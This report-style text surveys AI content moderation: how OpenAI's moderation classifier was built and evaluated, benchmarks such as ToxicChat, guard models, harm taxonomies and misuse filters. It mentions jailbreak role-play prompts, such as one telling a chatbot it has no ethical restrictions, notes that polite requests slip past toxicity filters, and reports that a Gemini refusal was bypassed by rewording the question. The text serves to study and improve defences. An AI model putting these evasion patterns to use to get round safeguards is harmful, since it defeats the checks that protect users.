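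OpenAI also had to make sure the labels were right, so it held regular meetings about borderline cases and rewrote its instructions afterwards. For each category, auditors checked ten texts that people had labelled harmful and ten that the model rated as probably harmful. OpenAI split the training data in two, trained a model on each half and used it to score the other half. It then audited some of the texts where model and label disagreed, and if more than 30% of the audited labels were wrong, labellers redid the whole disputed set.

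### Training text written by GPT-3

Public datasets had almost nothing on self-harm or graphic violence, so the researchers used GPT-3 to write the first examples. One prompt template specified the type of self-harm, the narrator, when it happened, the kind of text and a word that had to appear, such as "camera". They varied these details so the examples wouldn't sound alike. The classifier got worse when they added twice as many generated texts as they had labelled ones and took each label from the prompt instead of asking a person.

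The researchers also used synthetic text to counter identity-term bias. An early version of the model had labelled "black women" as hateful with high confidence. They wrote templates such as "[subject] is selfish" and filled them either with a social group, which made the sentence hateful, or with an object such as "black blanket", which made it safe. They hoped to teach the model that neither an insult nor a group name was enough by itself to make a sentence hateful.

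Jigsaw's remedy added harmless text about the affected groups. In OpenAI's templates, by contrast, all the sentences about groups were hateful and the safe ones were about objects. The model could learn from these templates that "black" is often harmless, but not that "Latino" is. This may not have mattered much, because the rest of the training data contained neutral mentions of groups, but it is one possible reason some of the bias remained.

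### Making comments and prompts look alike

The public datasets had labels but were a poor match for OpenAI's traffic, and the traffic at first had no labels. Markov and colleagues tried to use both through domain adversarial training, which resembles the method Xia and colleagues had used to hide dialect from a classifier. Their version has three parts:

- The encoder, *f_z*, turns a text *x* into a list of numbers.
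- The classifier, *f_c*, predicts the harm categories from that list. Its error on labelled texts is *L_c*.
- The critic, *f_d*, turns the same list into a single number.

The critic's aim is to give public texts and production texts different numbers on average. The gap between the two averages is

L_d = | average of f_d(f_z(x)) over public texts − average of f_d(f_z(x)) over production texts |

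and the whole system solves

min over θ_z, θ_c of [ L_c + λ × (max over θ_d of L_d) ]

Here θ_z, θ_c and θ_d are the adjustable weights of the encoder, classifier and critic, and λ, set at 0.01, controls how much the gap counts. Training adjusts the critic to widen the gap and the encoder to narrow it while preserving the information needed for classification. Suppose the critic's average output is 0.5 for tweets and 0.1 for prompts, mainly because the tweets contain hashtags. The encoder can shrink this gap of 0.4 by no longer representing hashtags, which also prevents the classifier from using them.

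A critic could widen the gap by scaling up its weights without learning anything, so the researchers kept every weight between −0.01 and 0.01. With that restriction, the largest gap the critic can reach approximates the Wasserstein distance, a standard measure of how far apart two collections are. Training the critic requires only the source of each text, so unlabelled prompts are enough.

The table shows the AUPRC on a validation set of OpenAI's traffic, averaged over three training runs. The training data starts with about 90,000 public texts. The next step adds 69,000 synthetic texts, and the last adds 60,000 labelled texts from production. "Adv." marks the versions with domain adversarial training.

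| Category | Public | Public, adv. | + synthetic | + synthetic, adv. | + production | + production, adv. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 0.417 | 0.491 | 0.551 | 0.476 | 0.843 | 0.818 |
| Self-harm | 0.063 | 0.281 | 0.086 | 0.296 | 0.621 | 0.632 |
| Graphic violence | 0.165 | 0.453 | 0.093 | 0.507 | 0.443 | 0.533 |
| Sexual | 0.698 | 0.730 | 0.726 | 0.745 | 0.943 | 0.939 |

For hate, adding synthetic text raised the AUPRC by 0.134. Adding a slightly smaller number of labelled texts from the real traffic the filter would screen then raised it by another 0.292, more than anything else the researchers tried. Domain adversarial training was most useful before those labels existed. Once they did, it improved five of the eight outputs and slightly worsened the other three, including hate.

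The self-harm figures are less certain. The validation set in the active learning test had about 5,500 texts, and a random sample of that size would contain only two to five about self-harm. Unless the researchers added more, a few texts could have changed the score a lot.

### The comparison with Perspective

Markov and colleagues then compared their classifier with Perspective on their own public test set and on several from other sources, including TweetEval, a collection of labelled tweets, and Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. All figures are AUPRC.

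| Test set | Label | Perspective | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's | Sexual | 0.871 | 0.970 |
| OpenAI's | Hate | 0.691 | 0.797 |
| OpenAI's | Violence | 0.520 | 0.737 |
| OpenAI's | Harassment | 0.390 | 0.619 |
| Jigsaw's | Toxic | 0.977 | 0.930 |
| Jigsaw's | Obscene | 0.950 | 0.835 |
| Jigsaw's | Insult | 0.881 | 0.855 |
| Jigsaw's | Threat | 0.749 | 0.614 |
| Jigsaw's | Identity hate | 0.664 | 0.689 |
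| TweetEval | Offensive | 0.792 | 0.702 |
| TweetEval | Hate | 0.596 | 0.647 |
| Stormfront | Hate | 0.875 | 0.905 |

OpenAI's classifier did better than Perspective on all of OpenAI's labels, while Perspective did better on four of Jigsaw's five, even though OpenAI had trained on half of Jigsaw's training data. Much of this comes from mismatched categories. OpenAI had no score for obscenity, so the researchers used its score for sexual content, which an ordinary swear word may not raise. To predict sexual content with Perspective, they used the highest of its scores for sexually explicit text, profanity and flirtation, so a comment containing only swearing could score as sexual. OpenAI's violence category also includes graphic violence, which Perspective's threat score doesn't cover.

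The hate category allows the fairest comparison because both services had a close equivalent. OpenAI's classifier did better on it in all four test sets, by margins of 0.03 to 0.11, with the largest margin on OpenAI's own data. This suggests a real but modest advantage, though a newspaper looking for rude comments would still have been better off with Perspective.

### Faults that OpenAI admitted

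To find out what the classifier was reacting to, the researchers deleted tokens one at a time from harmful training texts until the score fell below 0.8. This shortened the average text from 722 characters to 16. They judged about 97% of the fragments to be unsafe, but they relied on keywords and other companies' filters, which may make the same mistakes as the classifier. The remaining 3% included full stops, memorised passages and pieces of misspelled words. For example, when an insult had spaces between its letters, the classifier reacted only to the last two letters.

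A "#" also raised the hate score, probably because so many of the hateful training examples were tweets. To correct this, the researchers added synthetic text and changed the mix of training data.

They did not fully solve the identity-term problem. The word "gay" could still raise the hate score, and "her" could raise the score for sexual content. Only about 5% of the training texts were non-English, and the researchers had not rigorously tested the classifier on other languages.

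### From the first endpoint to the current one

The endpoint launched without its harassment category, which OpenAI was still improving. OpenAI announced a new text moderation model on 25 January 2024 in *New embedding models and API updates*. Maginative's *OpenAI Announces Model Updates and Even Lower Costs* gives its name as text-moderation-007.

A bigger change came on 26 September 2024 with omni-moderation, a classifier based on GPT-4o. According to OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024), it accepts images as well as text in six of its categories, and two new categories for advice on wrongdoing brought the total to 13. In OpenAI's own test of 40 languages, it improved on the previous model by an average of 42%, with gains in all but one language. The AUPRC for Telugu was 6.4 times as high as before, partly because the previous model was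 so weak outside English.

OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives the new model's AUPRC on text in each category, which the table compares with the 2022 results.

| Category | 2022 model | 2024 model |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 0.619 | 0.832 |
| Graphic violence | 0.606 | 0.822 |
| Violence | 0.737 | 0.875 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.764 | 0.872 |
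| Self-harm | 0.807 | 0.841 |
| Hate | 0.797 | 0.790 |
| Hateful threats | 0.727 | 0.711 |
| Sexual content | 0.970 | 0.950 |

The comparison is rough because the document links to several test sets besides the 2022 one, and some of the newer categories did not exist in 2022, so OpenAI must have changed or extended the labels. Still, the figures for hate did not rise even though the underlying model is far more capable. On bias, the document repeats the 2022 account of the templates and the rise from 0.417 to 0.551. Those figures come from an earlier classifier, so they don't measure how the current one treats the word "gay".

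OpenAI shut down the text-moderation models on 27 October 2025. Since 4 June 2026, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*, developers have been able to get moderation scores in the same response as a model's answer. In November 2026 OpenAI added a separate image classifier for child sexual abuse material. Only approved organisations can use this classifier.

The current endpoint returns a score between 0 and 1 and a yes-or-no flag for each category. OpenAI's developer guide, *Moderation*, shows the result for a frame from a war film, which was flagged for violence with a score of 0.86 but not for graphic violence, where it scored 0.38. An image sent without text always scores 0 in the seven text-only categories, including sexual content involving minors, so a developer could mistake the zero for evidence that the image contains no such content.

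The endpoint doesn't block anything by itself. The language model writes its answer as usual, and the developer's program has to read the scores and decide what to do. If the program shows the answer word by word as the model writes it, the scores arrive only after the user has seen the whole answer. According to the guide, a refusal may also trigger a flag because it mentions the harmful subject, and developers should treat scores as signals rather than automatic decisions.

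### Similar services from other companies

The four standard categories in Microsoft's filter match the four areas OpenAI's endpoint covered at launch. The filter grades content in each category by severity, from safe to high, and the customer chooses the level at which it blocks.

Google's filter for developers using its Gemini models, like Perspective's score, measures how likely text is to be unsafe rather than how severe it is. *Advancing Content Moderation* (AlDahoul, Tan and colleagues, 2024) describes the filter's settings, which cover harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit text and dangerous content. A developer can turn blocking off, or block text with a high, medium or even low probability of being unsafe. Even with blocking off, Gemini 1.5 Pro refused to classify some images of nudity until the researchers reworded their question.

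Amazon has a toxicity detector for transcribed speech, with categories for sexual harassment, hate speech, threats, abuse, profanity, insults and graphic material. These are much closer to Perspective's attributes than to OpenAI's categories. For language models, Amazon offers Bedrock Guardrails.

Mistral, a French AI company, launched a moderation service in November 2024 with one endpoint for single texts and another for conversations. Its nine categories include personal data and medical, legal and financial advice, which comment moderators would not normally consider abuse.

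A general model with a short instruction can be at least as accurate as a dedicated service. AlDahoul and colleagues report that GPT-4o classified 800 photographs, half of which showed naked people, with 96% accuracy, compared with 87% for Microsoft's image filter and 84% for Amazon's. They took the Microsoft and Amazon figures from earlier work, and the result applies only to nudity in photographs.

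### Free use and its terms

When the endpoint opened, OpenAI made it free for content from its own API and did not support its use on other content. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI Releases New Improved GPT Based Moderation Tools* reported that OpenAI required many applications to use it. OpenAI had an interest in this because the filter reduced misuse of its models.

By September 2024 OpenAI was offering the service free to all developers, with limits on how many requests each could send. It said users included social media platforms and ElevenLabs, which scans the output of its own audio products, so the old restriction no longer applied. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* now recommends the endpoint but says developers may prefer to build their own filter.

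Few small companies could repeat the work that Markov and colleagues describe, so without OpenAI's free endpoint many would probably use a word list or no filter at all. But companies that use the endpoint have to accept OpenAI's categories. The developer of a children's game who wants to block swearing needs a second filter, because none of the 13 categories covers profanity.

### The name that can point to a new model

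Hartmann and colleagues complain that OpenAI can change the model behind the endpoint. They are referring to "omni-moderation-latest", an alias for the newest version. Most of OpenAI's sample code uses this alias. OpenAI says it plans to keep upgrading the model and that developers who set their own thresholds may have to adjust them. But in 2024 it promised that scores would be much more consistent between future versions, because it had calibrated them to reflect the probability of a violation.

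The complaint is only partly fair, because developers don't have to use the alias. OpenAI's *Moderations*, the technical reference for the endpoint, also lists "omni-moderation-2024-09-26", which is a fixed version. Perspective never offered that option. Since this is the only dated omni-moderation model listed, the alias has probably referred to the same model for more than two years.

OpenAI can shut down a fixed version too, as it did with text-moderation-007, the model to which both its "latest" and "stable" aliases pointed. OpenAI's *Deprecations* shows that the company shut down all three names 21 months after announcing the model, with six months' notice. Since then, nobody outside OpenAI has been able to repeat a measurement made with it.

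## Why filters trained on social media miss chatbot prompts

OpenAI trained its classifier partly on its own traffic because public datasets had transferred badly to that traffic. People write differently to a chatbot than to one another. A racist comment on social media contains the offensive words, but someone who wants the same material from a chatbot asks for it, often politely. *ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "Could you please provide an IQ ranking based on people's races? Thanks!" The wording is civil, and anything offensive would be in the chatbot's answer.

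Other harmful prompts are instructions or role-play. In one of their examples, the user tells the chatbot that it is Stephen King and free to swear. In another, the user asks it to be "Peebo", an invented bot with no ethical restrictions. Such prompts may not mention a harmful subject, because the real request comes in a later message. They can also be long. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) collected a million ChatGPT conversations in which user messages averaged 296 tokens, although a few very long ones raise the mean. If Perspective did score only the first 501 characters, a harmful request at the end of a long role-play would not have affected its score.

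Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) add in *Llama Guard*, the paper on Meta's first guard model, that existing moderation tools did not distinguish a user's text from a chatbot's, although users mostly ask for help and chatbots mostly provide it.

### ToxicChat

Lin and colleagues measured the effect of these differences on prompts that people typed into the public demo of Vicuna, an open chatbot, between 30 March and 12 April 2023. They kept only the first message of each conversation and removed personal information, very short prompts and the few that weren't in English. The finished set has 10,166 prompts.

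Four of the researchers did the labelling, using a definition from a 2019 contest on offensive language in social media. In a trial of 720 prompts, their labels agreed 96% of the time. Much of that agreement could be chance, because two people who each marked 7% of prompts as toxic at random would agree on 87%. For the full set, two researchers read each prompt and settled their disagreements by discussion, then used GPT-4 to look for toxic prompts they had missed. They found 7.1% of the prompts toxic, including jailbreaks, which made up 1.75% of the set.

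To save work, the researchers first ran 7,599 of the prompts through Perspective and treated the 4,668 that scored below about 0.037 as harmless without reading them. They then tested several filters on half of the finished set and trained RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, on different datasets to see which worked best.

| Filter | Precision | Recall | F1 | Recall on jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
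| Perspective, threshold 0.7 | 90.9% | 2.7% | 5.3 | 1.2% |
| OpenAI's endpoint | 84.3% | 11.7% | 20.6 | 10.5% |
| HateBERT, trained on posts from banned Reddit forums | 6.3% | 77.3% | 11.6 | 60.5% |
| RoBERTa trained on tweets | 22.6% | 15.9% | 18.6 | 7.9% |
| RoBERTa trained on Jigsaw comments | 57.1% | 19.0% | 28.4 | 4.7% |
| RoBERTa trained on conversations with older bots | 59.5% | 46.7% | 51.6 | 32.3% |
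| RoBERTa trained on six older datasets together | 50.2% | 37.2% | 42.7 | 5.1% |
| RoBERTa trained on ToxicChat | 75.9% | 68.7% | 72.1 | 83.5% |

The percentages for Perspective imply that it flagged 11 prompts, 10 of them correctly, and missed more than 350, so its high precision comes from a very small sample. OpenAI's endpoint flagged about 51 prompts and was right about 43. HateBERT flagged nearly nine prompts in ten and was right slightly less often than random selection would have been.

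The RoBERTa rows are the best evidence that the kind of training text matters, since the model is the same in each. RoBERTa did much better when trained on conversations with older bots than on tweets or comments. It did worse when trained on six combined datasets than on those conversations alone, so more text didn't make up for the wrong kind.

Lin and colleagues also gave the model Vicuna's answer as input. This raised F1 from 72.1 to 72.6, a smaller difference than the variation between training runs.

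### Threshold, definition or unfamiliar text

Perspective's recall was only 2.7% because nearly all toxic prompts scored far below the 0.7 threshold that Jigsaw recommended. Its scores were still useful for pre-sorting, since most toxic prompts scored higher than most harmless ones. In the trial, a cut-off of 0.037 would have missed only 1 toxic prompt in 48 while clearing about 60% of all prompts. That cut-off wouldn't be practical for blocking, though, because about five in six of the flags would be wrong.

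If anything, the pre-sorting biased the test in Perspective's favour. When a toxic prompt scored below 0.037, the researchers labelled it harmless, so it didn't count as a miss.

Other tests of OpenAI's endpoint show how its results change with the threshold. In *Toxicity Detection for Free*, Hu, Piet and colleagues (2024) found that only 14.9% of ToxicChat's toxic prompts scored above 0.5, so they measured recall at fixed false positive rates instead of at that threshold. LMSYS's *ToxicChat-T5-Large Model Card*, written by ToxicChat's developers, gives results for the January 2024 endpoint at a threshold of 0.02. The other false positive rates in the table are calculated from published precision and recall.

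| Filter and threshold | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own flags, 2023 | 11.7% | 0.2% |
| OpenAI, threshold set for 1% false positives | 39% | 1% |
| OpenAI, threshold 0.02 | 69.9% | 4.4% |
| OpenAI, threshold set for 10% false positives | 86% | 10% |
| RoBERTa trained on ToxicChat | 68.7% | 1.7% |

If OpenAI's threshold were set to match RoBERTa's false positive rate of 1.7%, it would probably catch about half of the toxic prompts. The threshold therefore explains roughly two-thirds of the gap between 11.7% and 68.7%. The definition of toxicity and the unfamiliar text would together explain the remaining 20 or so percentage points.

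The most obvious difference in definition, the lack of a jailbreak category in Perspective and OpenAI's endpoint, explains little of their low recall. Jailbreaks made up about a quarter of the toxic prompts, but excluding them raises recall only to about 3% for Perspective and about 12% for OpenAI's endpoint. Sexual requests may matter more for Perspective, because a polite request for an erotic story contains no insult.

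Giving a filter the right definition helps only a little. Llama Guard takes its list of categories from the prompt, so Inan and colleagues could give it each test's own list. On OpenAI's public test set, this raised its AUPRC only from 0.837 to 0.847, though adding a few examples per category raised it to 0.872. On ToxicChat, Llama Guard reached 0.626 with the matching definition, compared with 0.588 for OpenAI's endpoint and 0.532 for Perspective. *Realistic Evaluation of Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2024) reports a similar result for chatbot answers. Of 210 answers that Perspective had scored above 0.9 on at least one attribute, Llama Guard classified 49 as unsafe, and 68 after the researchers gave it Perspective's definitions.

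Labelled examples help more, but a filter trained on them learns both what prompts look like and how a particular group of people judges borderline cases. An experiment by Hu and colleagues helps to separate these two effects. Their detector, MULI, feeds a chatbot's scores for every possible first token of its reply into a logistic regression. These scores are useful because a chatbot trained to refuse toxic requests often begins a refusal with "Sorry", and the probability of such openings rises for a toxic prompt even when the chatbot goes on to comply.

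MULI had an AUPRC of 0.913 on ToxicChat's test half when trained on ToxicChat, and 0.796 when trained on other prompts from the same website, which Hu's team had labelled. OpenAI's moderation endpoint had 0.631. Training on chatbot prompts may explain the roughly 17-point gap between the endpoint and the lower MULI score, though MULI's different design probably accounts for some of it. The further 12 points or so may come from training on ToxicChat's own labels and selection of prompts.

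If the remaining 20 points of recall divide in the same proportion, the threshold caused about two-thirds of OpenAI's shortfall, distribution shift caused a fifth, and differences in definition caused the rest. These numbers come from experiments with different versions of the data and the endpoint, so only the threshold's large share is reasonably certain. Perspective's AUPRC was not much lower than OpenAI's, so the threshold was probably Perspective's main problem too.

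ToxicChat is also a narrow sample, containing only the first messages of English conversations with one demo over two weeks. Many visitors came to test the models. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) finds that adversarial and explicit prompts on the demo's website come near the start of sessions, which is the only part ToxicChat includes.

Even among prompts from that website, results depend on which ones researchers pick. In the sample that Hu's team labelled, 71.5% of the toxic prompts scored above 0.5 on OpenAI's endpoint. At a false positive rate of 1%, the endpoint caught 82% of the toxic prompts, twice its recall on ToxicChat. Hu's team attributes the difference to their sample having fewer ambiguous prompts.

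### Disagreement in the chat logs

Larger logs of real conversations let researchers find misses another way, by running two filters on the same messages. From April 2023 to May 2024, Zhao and colleagues offered free access to ChatGPT to people who agreed to have their conversations published. For *ShareChat*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) gathered 142,808 conversations from links that users of ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude had made public. Both teams used OpenAI's moderation endpoint and Detoxify, the open classifier trained on Jigsaw's comments, and set Detoxify's threshold at 0.1.

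| Log | Users' messages flagged by Detoxify | By OpenAI | Chatbots' messages flagged by Detoxify | By OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 8.1% | 6.1% | 3.9% | 5.2% |
| ShareChat | 4.1% | 2.9% | 1.6% | 3.2% |

In WildChat, at least one of the two tools flagged 10.5% of users' messages, but both flagged only 3.7%. Zhao and colleagues read some of the messages that only one tool had flagged and judged most of those flags correct. If every flag was correct, OpenAI's endpoint caught 58% of the harmful messages that the tools found between them, and Detoxify caught 78%. These percentages don't count harmful messages that both tools missed. Detoxify's result also supports the point about thresholds, since a model trained on comments found many harmful prompts once the threshold was low enough.

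In both logs, Detoxify flagged more of what users wrote and OpenAI's endpoint flagged more of what chatbots wrote. This may be because users swear more, while a chatbot can write an erotic scene without swearing. In WildChat, sexual content accounted for 88.5% of the user messages that OpenAI's endpoint flagged.

Yan and colleagues point out that people choose which conversations to share, and few would publish one they were ashamed of. The lower rates in ShareChat therefore don't show that people had become better behaved by 2025.

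*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) presents a million conversations from the Vicuna demo and a related site where visitors compare chatbots. OpenAI's moderation endpoint flagged 5% of the conversations, but the researchers warned that it had probably missed many more. They picked 110 messages, most of them toxic, that one version of the endpoint had not flagged, and used other systems to sort them into OpenAI's categories. GPT-4 had an F1 of 0.71, and the next version of the endpoint had 0.36. Because the researchers chose messages that the earlier version had missed, the endpoint's low score is a poor measure of its ordinary recall.

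Fine-tuning Vicuna for moderation raised its F1 from 0.35 to 0.65. The toxic messages in its training data were all ones that the moderation endpoint had flagged, yet the model learned to recognise some that the endpoint had missed.

### Guard models on real prompts

The gap has largely closed for filters trained on prompts like the ones in the test. The ToxicChat developers' T5 model, from January 2024, reached an F1 of 82.2 on a revised version of ToxicChat. Other filters still have a gap, but many guard models now have it because they were trained on prompts that people or language models wrote for training or testing, which also differ from ordinary traffic. Llama Guard's training prompts came from people trying to provoke a chatbot, and its AUPRC was 0.945 on held-out prompts of the same kind but 0.626 on ToxicChat.

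The pattern was still there in October 2025. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba's largest Qwen3Guard model had an F1 of 88.9 on WildGuardTest, a set of partly machine-written prompts, but 68.9 on ToxicChat. It scored 100 on HarmBench, but that set contains only harmful requests, so a filter that flagged everything would also score 100.

The 68.9 score is for a strict mode, which treats controversial prompts as unsafe. The loose mode, which allows them, scored higher on ToxicChat. This suggests that many of the strict mode's errors there were false alarms, whereas the 2023 filters had erred mostly by missing harmful prompts.

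*GuardEval* (Machlovi, Saleki and colleagues, 2026) tested five filters on ToxicChat's prompts. It scored them by macro F1, which averages the F1 for toxic prompts with the F1 for harmless ones and so gives much higher numbers than the F1 for toxic prompts alone.

| Filter | Macro F1 on ToxicChat prompts |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's endpoint | 0.610 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.700 |
| WildGuard | 0.708 |
| ShieldGemma | 0.784 |
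| GGuard, the researchers' own model | 0.820 |

Converted to this measure, the endpoint's 2023 result is about 0.59, and the result for the RoBERTa model trained on ToxicChat is about 0.85. If Machlovi's team kept the original mix of toxic and harmless prompts, OpenAI's default flags had barely improved on this set since 2023, and none of the five filters matched the small RoBERTa model, which had been trained on chatbot prompts. GGuard was also trained on ToxicChat data, along with a dozen other collections, but it still flagged a request for a Python script that uploads images with comments in the style of Donald Trump.

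Researchers have few newer labelled sets of real prompts to check this against. *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a 2026 comparison by Artificial Analysis and NVIDIA, used three test sets, of which only ToxicChat was drawn from real traffic. ToxicChat's prompts date from the spring of 2023, before people routinely gave chatbots files to read or tasks to carry out. Developers can also train filters on its public half, as Machlovi's team did, so a high score may partly reflect training on prompts from the same website.

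*RealHarm* (2025) uses newer material, published failures of chatbots that companies had deployed. OpenAI's endpoint, Perspective and Microsoft's filter each detected between 10% and 50% of the unsafe conversations, with few false positives. Some of the failures broke rules specific to the company, such as a ban on making commitments to customers. A general filter has no category for a friendly message that promises a refund the company doesn't offer.

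## How harm categories grew from offensive speech to dangerous help

Every filter works from a harm taxonomy, a list of defined categories that its developers want it to detect. Jigsaw's list for Perspective described ways a comment can upset its readers. The newest misuse classifiers use lists of the kinds of help that could let someone cause a disaster. Several lists in between include both kinds of category.

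Meta's first Llama Guard (2023) had more categories for crime and self-harm than for offensive text. MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, drew up a longer list of hazards in 2024, and later versions of Llama Guard follow an early form of it. Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues at NVIDIA built a combined list in *AEGIS2.0* (2025), starting from categories that overlapped with those of Perspective, OpenAI's endpoint, Llama Guard and MLCommons.

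The table sorts each list's categories into two groups, though some, such as violence, belong partly in both.

| List | Offensive or disturbing text | Harmful help, advice or disclosures |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective, from 2017 | Toxicity, severe toxicity, insult, profanity, identity attack, threat, sexually explicit text | |
| OpenAI's endpoint, 2022 | Sexual content, hate, violence, harassment | Support for self-harm |
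| Llama Guard, 2023 | Violence and hate, sexual content | Illegal weapons, controlled substances, criminal planning, suicide and self-harm |
| MLCommons, 2024 | Hate, sexual content, defamation | Violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, indiscriminate weapons, suicide and self-harm, specialised advice, privacy, intellectual property |
| OpenAI's endpoint, 2024 | Same as in 2022 | Self-harm, advice on wrongdoing, advice on violent wrongdoing |
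| AEGIS2.0, 2025 | Hate, sexual content, sexual content involving minors, violence, threats, harassment, profanity | Illegal weapons, controlled substances, criminal planning, suicide and self-harm, privacy, and nine finer categories such as malware and fraud |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5's filters, 2025 | | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
| OpenAI's extra checks, 2026 | | Cybersecurity, biology |
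| Claude Fable 5's filters, 2026 | | Cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, copying of the model's abilities, some AI development |

Perspective and the Fable 5 filters have no category in common, so a company that wants both kinds of protection needs both kinds of filter. OpenAI runs its own checks for dangerous requests separately from its moderation endpoint. Developers can't use the endpoint to find out whether a request will trip those checks, because the endpoint has no category for hacking or biology.

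Ghosh and colleagues also let their labellers extend the list by marking any unsafe text that fitted no category as "Other" and describing the danger. The researchers grouped these descriptions into nine finer categories, including malware, fraud and manipulation. They then trained a guard model and found that naming the nine categories in its prompt made it better even at simply classifying text as safe or unsafe. They attribute this to one of the datasets, which contained many requests about phishing and malware, topics missing from the core list.

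### Why polite requests score low

Jigsaw's crowd-workers judged whether a comment might make someone leave a discussion. Most of them would probably have rated a polite request for ransomware (a program that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) as non-toxic, which would have been correct under that definition. A classifier trained on many such judgements learns that insults and obscenities raise the score and that technical vocabulary does not, so it can score a rant about a parking fine higher than a polite request for something dangerous.

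Changing the threshold doesn't fix this. A lower threshold caught more of the toxic prompts in ToxicChat because most of them scored higher than most harmless ones. But the ransomware request contains no toxic language that would make a toxicity classifier score it above a polite question about backup software, and no threshold can separate two texts with the same score.

A misuse classifier has to judge what Anthropic calls "uplift", help that a malicious user couldn't get from another source. Uplift depends on the model as well as the request, whereas an insult is equally rude whichever program reads it. A question about software flaws may be harmless when a weak model answers it but dangerous when a strong one does, so it can make sense to pass a flagged request to a weaker model.

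The purpose of a request is often unclear. Anthropic notes that scientists developed captopril, a blood pressure drug, by isolating toxic components of snake venom, but a poisoner could also describe isolating them as research.

OpenAI's 2024 categories for advice on wrongdoing are a halfway stage between offensive speech and dangerous help. They cover requests for help, including trivial ones such as how to shoplift, but they are based on whether the act is wrong, regardless of how much the answer adds to what anyone can look up.

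### From labelled categories to written policies

Adding a category to OpenAI's 2022 classifier required collecting labels and training a new output. Llama Guard takes its categories from the prompt, so an operator can change them without retraining.

A model can receive a new policy without following it closely. Meta trained Llama Guard on its own six categories, and giving it the categories behind OpenAI's public test set barely improved its results on that set. Sources therefore describe Llama Guard differently. Help Net Security's *Google study finds LLMs are embedded at every stage of abuse detection*, a news report on a survey of the field, credits it with adapting to new policies. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) counts three models as steerable by a written policy, including gpt-oss-safeguard but not Llama Guard.

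Policies on hate speech look much alike from one website to the next. A model can score well by recognising what people usually call hate, without using the policy at all. Chakrabarti and colleagues tried to prevent this by training their model, CoPE, on policies that contradict one another:

1. They wrote a moderately strict policy for each of seven subjects: hate speech, sexual content, self-harm, harassment, violent threats, drug sales and toxicity.
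2. They had a language model rewrite each policy in different words with the same meaning.
3. They labelled the same texts under both versions with an automated tool. People read only the texts on which the two labels differed, then clarified the policy. They repeated this until the two sets of labels agreed with an F1 above 0.9.
4. They wrote four stricter or looser variants of each policy. For some subjects, they also made small changes to each variant, such as removing one protected group. Every variant got its own labels for the same texts.
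5. They trained a language model with nine billion parameters to read a policy and a text and answer 0 or 1.

The training data then contained identical texts with opposite labels. An insult might break a strict policy but be allowed under one that bans only threats, so a model that ignored the policy would get one of the two labels wrong.

The table gives F1 scores in per cent. The blanks are subjects outside a model's own taxonomy.

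| Test | CoPE | GPT-4o | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 91 | 87 | 74 | 80 |
| Hate speech, Ethos | 84 | 84 | 83 | 82 |
| Toxicity | 90 | 75 | | |
| Sexual content | 89 | 82 | 60 | 85 |
| Self-harm | 88 | 88 | 73 | 78 |
| Harassment | 73 | 30 | | 52 |

CoPE beats or ties GPT-4o in every row. But Ethos is the only outside test set, and on it the four models score within two points of one another. The researchers produced the other sets themselves, so CoPE may have had an advantage in matching their interpretation of a policy. GPT-4o was also well over a year old by December 2025, so the results don't show how CoPE would compare with the strongest models of that time.

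The method suits comment moderation better than misuse prevention. Chakrabarti and colleagues avoided rules that depend on the writer's intentions or on whether a claim is true, because a reader can't determine either from the text. But someone judging a request about snake venom would first want to know the writer's intentions.

### Training data from written rules

Anthropic uses its written rules before training the filter. Its researchers write a "constitution", a set of rules about what the filter should block and allow, and use a language model to generate training examples from it.

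The classifier can therefore be small and fast, but changing the rules takes longer. Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the constitution for its biology filter, with advice from internal and external experts, before it could retrain the filter for the August 2026 update. An operator of gpt-oss-safeguard could have changed the policy in an afternoon, though somebody would still have had to check the new verdicts.

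The newer filters keep much of the older design. OpenAI's GPT-3 filter returned 0, 1 or 2, and CoPE returns 0 or 1. The Fable 5 filters cover a fixed list of subjects, and Anthropic still has to decide how suspicious a request must look to trigger them.

Developers also still start with too few real examples, as OpenAI did in 2022 when it had GPT-3 write its first examples of self-harm. Real requests for help with a bioweapon, for instance, are too rare to train on. Even for more common harms, Ghosh and colleagues had one model write answers to harmful prompts, found that it complied too often, and had another write 5,200 refusals. When language models label the data, those trained on human feedback tend to flag too much, while other instruction-trained models tend to flag too little, according to Help Net Security.

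### What happens to a flagged request

The first misuse classifiers on leading models had narrow targets. *OpenAI adds threat filter to its smartest models* (Gülen, 2025) reported that OpenAI had added a monitor for biological and chemical threats to o3 and o4-mini. Later that year, the filters on Claude Sonnet 4.5 screened only for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, according to Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API safety filters*.

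Anthropic changed its approach with Fable 5 in June 2026, saying it was no longer certain that blocking a narrow selection of bioweapons questions was enough. It said well-resourced attackers might want help with risky research, and models had become better at practical science. In one test, models of Fable 5's class predicted how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy. They did better than specialised protein models, although Anthropic had not trained them for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

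Fable 5 passed most questions about biology and chemistry to the weaker Opus 4.8. It did the same with hacking requests and suspected distillation (training a rival model on Claude's answers). In early data, fewer than 5% of sessions involved a switch. Anthropic says the conversation then stays on the weaker model until the user changes it back, and the filter may fire again because the original request is still in the conversation. Programs that use the API get a refusal unless their developers have set up a fallback.

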